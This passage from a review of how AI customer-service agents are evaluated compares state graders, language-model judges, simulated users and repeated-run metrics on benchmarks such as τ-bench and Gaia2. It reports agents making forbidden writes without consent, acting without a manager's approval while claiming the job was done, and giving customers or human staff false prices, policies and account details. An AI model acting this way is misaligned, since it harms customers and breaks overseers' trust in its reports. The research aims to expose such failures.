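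The judge was at least consistent, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged the same run twice. Judges aren't always this stable. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. In that benchmark, a language model writes new criteria for each task on every run, which gives it more room to vary. The agent's behaviour also changed between runs, so the judge doesn't account for the whole spread.

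Two annotators labelled 120 of Im's runs, without seeing the automatic verdicts, to find out whether the judge or the state grader was right. They confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden write in 11 runs. Im also scored the runs with a rule that doesn't use a language model. The rule passes a run if the agent's actions and the reference solution both include a write, or if neither does. In the table, the judges see full transcripts, whereas the main test shortened long ones.

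| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about a write caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State grader | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |

With shortened transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 forbidden writes, whether or not it had the policy.

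The rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden writes, because Im counted a write as forbidden only if the task expected no write, and the rule fails every run with an unexpected write. The number the judges missed is the informative result.

The rule does less well on other errors. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. Besides the 11 forbidden writes, the rule caught 13 runs in which the agent never made a required write. It missed 25 in which the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time. It would also pass an agent that made only one of two required changes, because it checks only whether any write took place. The rule still needs part of the answer key, although a company could supply that part by deciding in advance which types of request should lead to a write.

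GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the smaller judge without seeing the policy or an answer key. When given the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely correct. A developer who relied on that judge would spend most of their time investigating false alarms, or learn to ignore it.

Im weighted the 120 labelled runs to represent all 2,160 and estimated that in 18% of runs the state grader was also wrong about whether the agent had handled the task correctly. False fails made up 11.2% of all runs and false passes 7.0%. GPT-4.1-mini with the shortened transcripts had 1.8% false fails and 39.9% false passes. The state grader's error rate is nearly twice what Vaghasiya and colleagues found in retail, but the studies used different agents and tasks. In both studies, the state grader produced more false fails than false passes.

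The labels are themselves uncertain. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, initially disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 runs. They had the most trouble deciding whether the agent had followed the policy. The automatic graders also did poorly on that question. None of them matched the final labels more often than answering "yes" every time would have.

Im's rule also gives an estimate of how often agents make forbidden writes. Agents without safeguards made them in 58 of 300 airline runs (19.3%) but only 2 of 240 retail runs, probably because the airline tasks contain many more requests that the agent should refuse.

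The safeguards didn't significantly reduce these writes, and they sometimes blocked legitimate ones. In one retail run, the model that checked each write kept rejecting a valid change to an order because it couldn't confirm that the order was pending. The order's status came 950 characters into a tool result, but the checking model received only the first 800.

### Corrected task sets

Some false fails come from mistakes in the tasks, and several groups have repaired or removed the faulty ones. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The other 24 have faults such as wrong passenger details, ambiguous descriptions or dates in the past. Some of their answer keys contradict the airline's policy, for example by including cancellations that the policy forbids, so the grader passes an agent that makes an unwarranted call and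 fails one that correctly refuses.

Removing the faulty tasks raises the best accuracy from 58.8% on Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which uses all 50 tasks, to 83.1% on the clean set. If the two leaderboards use the same runs, the leader on the clean set passed at most about a third of the 24 excluded tasks. Wrong answer keys probably explain much of that low pass rate, though some of the excluded tasks may also have been harder.

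Faulty tasks distort measures of consistency even more. One such measure is pass^5, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of five attempts. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks had lowered frontier agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. An agent that reliably gives the correct answer will fail every attempt if the answer key is wrong.

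Corrections can also lower scores. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, measured the effects of its task repairs and scoring repairs separately. The task repairs removed a ceiling that invalid tasks had put on every model's accuracy. The scoring repairs made empty and malformed outputs count as failures, which substantially lowered the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B. The uncorrected benchmark therefore understates the gap between weak and strong agents.

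τ²-bench itself has changed. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared its files from June 2025 with those of τ³-bench, Sierra's revised version, from March 2026. Sierra had made substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, so airline scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. It hadn't changed a word of the airline or retail policy. The 29 include all seven tasks in which the study had found a loophole in the policy, which means that Sierra worked around the ambiguous rules by rewriting the tasks.

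Fixing a faulty task can also remove what made it useful. WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, asked agents to push back a meeting by two hours but also said that no meeting could end after 6 pm. The meeting would then have ended at 6:30, so refusing was correct, but the answer key counted it as wrong. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the maintainers shortened the delay so that the meeting now ends by 6 pm. The answer key is now correct, but the task no longer tests whether the agent notices the conflict. The maintainers could instead have kept the request and made refusal the correct answer.

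### Simulated users who give too much away

A simulated user's mistake can make a test uninformative even when the answer key is correct. Suppose a scenario has Dana, who has two pending orders, ask the agent to cancel "my order", to test whether the agent asks which one she means before cancelling. If the simulated Dana mistakenly includes the order number in her first message, a careful agent and a careless one will both cancel the right order. The grader correctly passes both, but neither run shows whether the agent would have asked.

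An invented detail can have the same effect, or it can make a good agent fail. In the ToolSandbox scenario where the agent has no way to get the current time, the simulated user might make one up. The agent could then reasonably call `timestamp_diff`, but the call would still trigger the minefield, and the agent would score zero for using information the user gave it.

Lu and colleagues annotated 1,032 ToolSandbox runs to measure how often the simulated user goes wrong. GPT-4o played both the agent and the user in these runs. The table shows the effect of the two additions to the simulated user's prompt described earlier.

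| Simulated user's prompt | Invented answers | Failures to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| With the knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| With the knowledge boundary and sample dialogue | 6.97% | 0.77% |

The knowledge boundary accounted for most of the drop in invented answers, while the sample dialogue helped more with getting the simulated user to follow instructions. In one failure to follow instructions, the simulated user began acting as the assistant.

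With both additions, about 8% of runs still contained an error. The rate was almost identical when the agent was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the errors shouldn't affect comparisons between agents. That conclusion assumes each error affects every agent equally, but a detail volunteered by the simulated user helps an agent that would have guessed and makes little difference to one that would have asked.

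Simulated users made more errors in τ²-bench. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. The simulated user's error rate was 47% in airline, 40% in retail and 16% in telecom. The rates of critical errors, which prevented the agent from completing the task, were 13%, 12% and 6%. (The table's caption reports no critical errors in telecom, but the table itself lists three.) Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower rate to the simulated user's tools, which limit what it can do and make its behavior depend less on how its instructions are worded.

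They call the remaining errors benign because the agent could still complete the task. That definition is reasonable for checking whether the simulator causes false failures. But if a simulated user gives information before the agent asks for it, the task becomes easier, so the error would normally count as benign even though it hides whether the agent would have asked.

Gholami and colleagues try to correct such errors before the agent sees them. In an optional step in ToolTurns, a language model checks each of the simulated user's messages for eleven kinds of fault and rewrites any message that has one. In a test on 1,272 messages, it rewrote 536, which then contained 41.2% fewer defects. People preferred the rewritten message in 63.3% of 120 pairs. However, the program that counted the defects looks for repetitive, empty or unhelpful messages, so the 41.2% doesn't show whether the simulated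 user gave away less information.

### Simulated users compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With most general-purpose models as the user, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time.

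Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated users are too easy to deal with. A real customer might begin by giving a first name and asking for help with a return, while a simulated one often supplies a full name, email address, order number and date, leaving the agent nothing to ask. Simulated users are also more polite and less likely to complain when the agent makes a mistake.

Volunteering information can't explain the whole difference. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, put nearly twice as many identifiers in each message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty following complicated role-play instructions. Some of the gap may also reflect human error, because if a participant forgets one of the customer's requests, the final database will be wrong even if the agent made no mistakes.

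After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had succeeded. They considered 70.6% of the officially failed runs successful, and 33% of the officially passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. These figures aren't the grader's error rate, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids. The study also used the original τ-bench tasks, including those with faulty answer keys.

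Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller overall gap. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The agent therefore averaged 50% with the simulated user, but 45.2% when people in the United States played the customers.

The differences are larger when tasks are grouped by how often the agent succeeded with the simulated user. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and in 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The method probably exaggerates the first difference, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. When the agent fails a task all five times, some of those failures may be bad luck, so it will tend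 to do better on such tasks in later runs with any user.

The choice of simulated user also affects the score. In the same study, a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of all retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A gap of a few points between two published scores may therefore not reflect a difference between the agents if the studies used different simulated users.

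Among real users, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent's results with the simulated user were also a worse guide to its results with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

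Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person may not be enough to make it realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings from the human conversations and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with human users. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

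## What does a correct end state leave unmeasured?

An agent can leave every record correct and still have skipped a required question, misled the customer or succeeded by chance. When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, they noted that a full reward might be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run, because an agent can issue a return without the customer's explicit agreement and still earn it. Later studies have re-examined runs that passed, repeated the same tasks many times and built simulated environments that change while the agent is working.

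### Passes that hide a violation

Cao and colleagues re-examined τ-bench runs that GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 had passed. They call a pass a "corrupt success" if the agent reached the right final state but broke a rule or misled the customer on the way. Their framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, applies six checks to each run. The examples below all come from airline runs that had earned the full reward.

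| Check | What it requires | A passing run that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the company's rules | The agent offered a $100 certificate to a customer who didn't qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent describes the rules correctly | The agent invented a 48-hour period for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims match its calls | The customer agreed to a transfer and the agent never made it |
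| Data faithfulness | Prices, dates and other details match the tool results | The agent quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542 |
| Intent adherence | The agent respects what the customer has asked for | The agent offered a transfer after the customer had refused one |
| Question fulfilment | The agent answers each direct question or explains why it can't | The agent transferred the customer without answering first |

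Each check, c₁ to c₆, is 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. If U is the benchmark's own verdict, the stricter verdict is

U′ = U × c₁ × c₂ × … × c₆,

so one violation turns a pass into a fail. Each model attempted every task four times. In the table, all figures are percentages. The first pair of results covers single runs, and the second pair covers tasks that the agent passed all four times.

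| Model and domain | Passes | With no violation | Passes all four | With no violation in any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 58 | 24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68 | 16 | 46 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

About 27% of GPT-5's passes contained a violation, and the share reached 78% for Mistral-Large-3 in the airline domain. Excluding passes with violations also reversed a ranking in retail, where Mistral-Large-3 had more passes than Kimi-K2-Thinking but far fewer without a violation.

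GPT-5 again judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that it had flagged and agreed with it on 124 (95%). In the other seven, the judge had misread the agent's behavior or attributed to it something the simulator did. The review covered only flagged passes, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Judging errors also matter more in the all-four column, where one incorrect flag in four runs is enough to fail a task.

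The violations vary a lot in seriousness. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that passengers can upgrade the cabin. In another, it moved a passenger to a connecting flight that leaves at 11 pm but gave the departure time as 5 pm. Both runs count equally as corrupt successes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk.

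Many of the violations are false statements, which counting tool calls would not detect. Policy faithfulness accounts for 48% of the errors in Kimi-K2-Thinking's flagged passes, and data faithfulness is the largest category for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5's largest category is policy compliance, which covers actions such as offering unauthorised compensation or transferring customers unnecessarily.

A tool call can also contain a false statement. In one run, a customer with regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which showed her true status, but transferred her to a human agent and called her a Gold member in the summary. The run passed because GPT-5 had made the required look-up and the database hadn't changed. A human agent who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

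The violation rate also depends on which rules the auditor enforces. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 (83%) Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had earned the full reward on τ²-bench. But the most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the agent's instructions forbid. It occurred in 128 of 140 Claude runs and seldom matters to a customer.

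The same audit found 11 cases in which the agent did arithmetic itself instead of calling the required calculator. In one, it correctly added $248 and $259, so the customer got the right answer even though a call was missing under the benchmark's rules. An auditor has to decide whether to report such an omission alongside a cancellation that never happened.

### When the benchmark rewards the missing call

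Some of the odd passes that Cao and colleagues found resulted from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change its date, then to add insurance, all of which the airline's policy forbids. GPT-5 refused each request and eventually offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allows. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message included the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking.

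The run passed because the database was unchanged. The run would have failed if the agent had made the booking the customer had just approved. A new booking would not have violated the task's written assertions, which require only that the original reservation stay the same, but the database comparison treats any change as an error. In another run, a widower agreed to a $771 booking, and that conversation also ended without the agent making it.

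These runs make the execution-consistency figures harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues say that the end-of-conversation marker was involved in four of Mistral-Large-3's 14 consistency cases, so those four don't necessarily show the agent failing to do what it said it would. GPT-5's emergency run still counts as a violation because, early in the conversation, it tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had explicitly refused.

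### Consent before a write

Consent is easier to define than good conduct in general, because the policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to get the user's consent before every write, but the reward does not depend on whether the agent did so.

Zhao and colleagues examined every write their models made in the airline and retail domains. They used GPT-5.4 to classify, from the dialogue before each write, whether the user had explicitly agreed to it. The percentages below are shares of writes, and a run may contain several writes.

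| Model | Airline writes | With consent | In passing runs | Retail writes | With consent | In passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 100.0% | 65.1% | 154 | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 100.0% | 62.3% | 154 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 36 | 100.0% | 52.8% | 146 | 98.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 98.1% | 55.6% | 164 | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25 | 92.0% | 40.0% | 134 | 82.8% | 50.0% |
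| GPT-5-mini | 37 | 89.2% | 59.5% | 163 | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66 | 28.8% | 36.4% | 196 | 34.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95 | 24.2% | 11.6% | 225 | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 43 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 91 | 34.1% | 4.4% |

Of Qwen3-14B's 66 airline writes, 19 had consent and 24 were in runs that passed, so at least five writes in passing runs lacked consent. The same calculation for its retail writes gives at least 32. These are minimums because some of the writes with consent were in runs that failed.

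The leading models asked for consent almost every time, so the missing check affects their scores much less. The gap between models is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain, but GPT-5.4's perfect score deserves some caution because GPT-5.4 was also the judge. Zhao and colleagues don't report having humans check these consent judgements.

A customer can say yes without knowing what they are agreeing to. In one of the passing airline runs that Cao and colleagues reviewed, the customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral-Large-3 charged $209. In the run with the wrong departure time, the system rejected the passenger's chosen certificate, and Kimi-K2-Thinking switched to a gift card without asking again. The answer key listed that gift card, so the database matched. A thorough consent check would compare the details the user approved with the arguments of the call that followed.

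### Passing once and passing every time

Even a run with no violations shows only that the agent behaved well once. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three passes in four runs, pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5, and pass^4 is 0. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one pass in k attempts. It suits tasks like programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep the one that works. A customer whose refund goes to the wrong card can't choose a better run.

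On the original τ-bench retail tasks, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single runs, but when each task was run eight times, it passed only about 25% of tasks in all eight runs. Li and colleagues tested consistency more thoroughly by running each of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks 20 times.

| Model | Passes on a single run | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 106 |
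| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 passes 66.50% of the 507 tasks on a single run and 47.53% (241 tasks) on all twenty runs. For most other models, Li and colleagues report a more lenient estimate, (c/n)^k, which gives a task passed 19 times out of 20 a score of 0.36 instead of 0. The counts in the table are therefore safer to compare than the published percentages.

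The fall to 47.53% is actually small compared with what equal odds would produce. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of passing every run of every task, its chance of passing one task 20 times would be

0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

The agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If it were equally likely to fail on every task, it would be unlikely to pass even one of the 507 tasks every time. The 106 tasks it never passed account for 2,120 failed runs, about 62% of its total. It passed another 160 tasks only some of the time, at an average rate of about 60%, and those tasks cause the whole drop from its average pass rate of 66.50% to the 47.53% of tasks it passed every time.

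Faulty answer keys could also make an agent fail the same task every time, but they can't explain most of these cases. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed every time can be passed.

Two models with similar single-run scores can behave differently over repeated runs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart on single runs, but Claude Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it passed on every run and more than twice as many that it failed on every run. A company might be able to exclude the kinds of request that Claude Opus 5 reliably gets wrong, but occasional failures spread over many kinds of request are harder to plan for.

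Running a test repeatedly can also expose an unwarranted call that a single run might miss. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to swap a hotel suite for a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. A single run would have a one-in-four chance of missing the breach. The state grader can detect the breach in this case because the expected database still contains the original booking.

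Part of the variation between runs comes from changes in the simulated user's wording. Li and colleagues regard their results as a measure of how well an agent handles different versions of the same conversation. But 20 passes don't show how the agent would cope with a customer who doesn't cooperate, changes goals or misremembers facts, because their simulated user never does these things.

Repeating a task also reveals only violations that the task gives the agent a chance to commit. Some violations require a rare database record, an ambiguous request or a particular sequence of questions, so *PROBE* (2026) trains an automated auditor to search for such situations and checks the full run against the policy. The auditor needs a carefully designed reward, because a simple one leads it to keep triggering the same easy omissions.

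### Clocks, other people and real consequences

The simulated worlds also leave out conditions that affect whether a call is necessary. In a typical benchmark, as in Dana's shop, nobody outside the conversation changes the data, no timer goes off later, and the agent has no time limit.

Meta's Gaia2 addresses much of this. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. The clock keeps running while the model writes its response, and scheduled events can change the simulated world in the meantime. In one task, the agent messages several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In another, it must update the calendar if a friend suggests a different time to view a property.

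*ARE* (2025), the first report on Gaia2 and its underlying software, contrasts this with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending business. Simulated time advances only when the agent acts, and new events such as customer purchases arrive together each morning. The agent has to respond to changes, but it can't miss a deadline by thinking for too long.

An agent can choose the right calls but make them too late, as the scores on Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks show. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on these tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting response time, its score on them rose to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models.

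Extra look-ups can also hurt an agent in Gaia2, though not in τ-bench, because Gaia2 has a running clock. Gaia2 doesn't penalise reads directly, but each one uses time and could make the agent miss a deadline. Yet models that made more tool calls tended to score higher across the benchmark, probably because they gathered more information before acting.

Some of Gaia2's scenarios include random tool failures, changes to the tools' schemas and irrelevant events such as spam emails. The best score on these scenarios was 35.4%. Retrying a failed call may be the right move when tools fail at random.

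These benchmarks only partly cover authentication. It isn't among the seven capabilities that Gaia2 tests. Thinkingbox's insurance tasks reject some runs in which the agent bypasses an identity check, but they grade only the final state. This can catch a skipped check when the caller would have failed it, because the agent should then leave the policy unchanged. If the caller is genuine, an agent that skips the check leaves the same database as one that performs it, so it could pass the task without verifying the caller.

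Pass-or-fail scores also give every mistake the same weight, whatever it costs. Suppose one agent passes 90% of its runs, and each failure leaves a request undone, which costs $5 to fix. A second agent passes 95%, but each failure sends a parcel to the wrong address and costs $60. The second agent has the higher score, but its mistakes cost an average of $3 per run, compared with $0.50 for the first. Gaia2 reports what each model costs to run, but its score doesn't include the harm a wrong action would do.

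### The case for grading the end state

Despite these gaps, comparing final states has practical advantages. Each τ-bench task has only one correct outcome, so a program can grade a run quickly and accept any valid route to that outcome. It always gives the same grade for the same final database.

Researchers who know the limitations of final-state grading often still rely on it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that it overlooks efficiency and interaction quality, but grades on the final state alone for simplicity and to keep its results comparable with other τ-bench scores.

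Checking the final state also catches failures that look like successes in the transcript. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed Thinkingbox runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one write call and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error, so a grader that looked only for these signs of completion would have passed them. The database comparison found an unintended extra change in 43% of the failures and a missing change in 25%, and some runs had both.

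Adding a language-model judge to every task would cover more, but Li and colleagues use one on only 30 tasks to keep the other results deterministic. They accept that in those other tasks, an agent can make the right change, misreport it to the user and still pass.

Gaia2 checks each write instead of only the final state. Its verifier compares the agent's writes with a list of expected ones, checking their number, arguments, timing and any required order. A program checks exact details such as record numbers, and a language model checks flexible ones such as the text of a message. This should catch a duplicate message that a loosely written state check would allow. It could also fail an agent that makes a wrong change and then reverses it, whereas a comparison of final databases would pass that agent.

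Froger and colleagues say checking actions scales better than comparing end states. On 450 hand-labelled runs, their verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone. That is good evidence against relying on the judge, but they didn't test an end-state comparison on the same runs.

Because the final-state check is inexpensive and repeatable, it can also serve as a reward for training agents. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning with this reward on separate tasks, Qwen3.8-27B left the hotel booking alone in all 20 runs. Kundu and Milletari report that the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. The reward could discourage the unauthorised hotel change because that change produced the wrong database, but it would not encourage an agent to ask for Dana's consent, because asking does not change the database.
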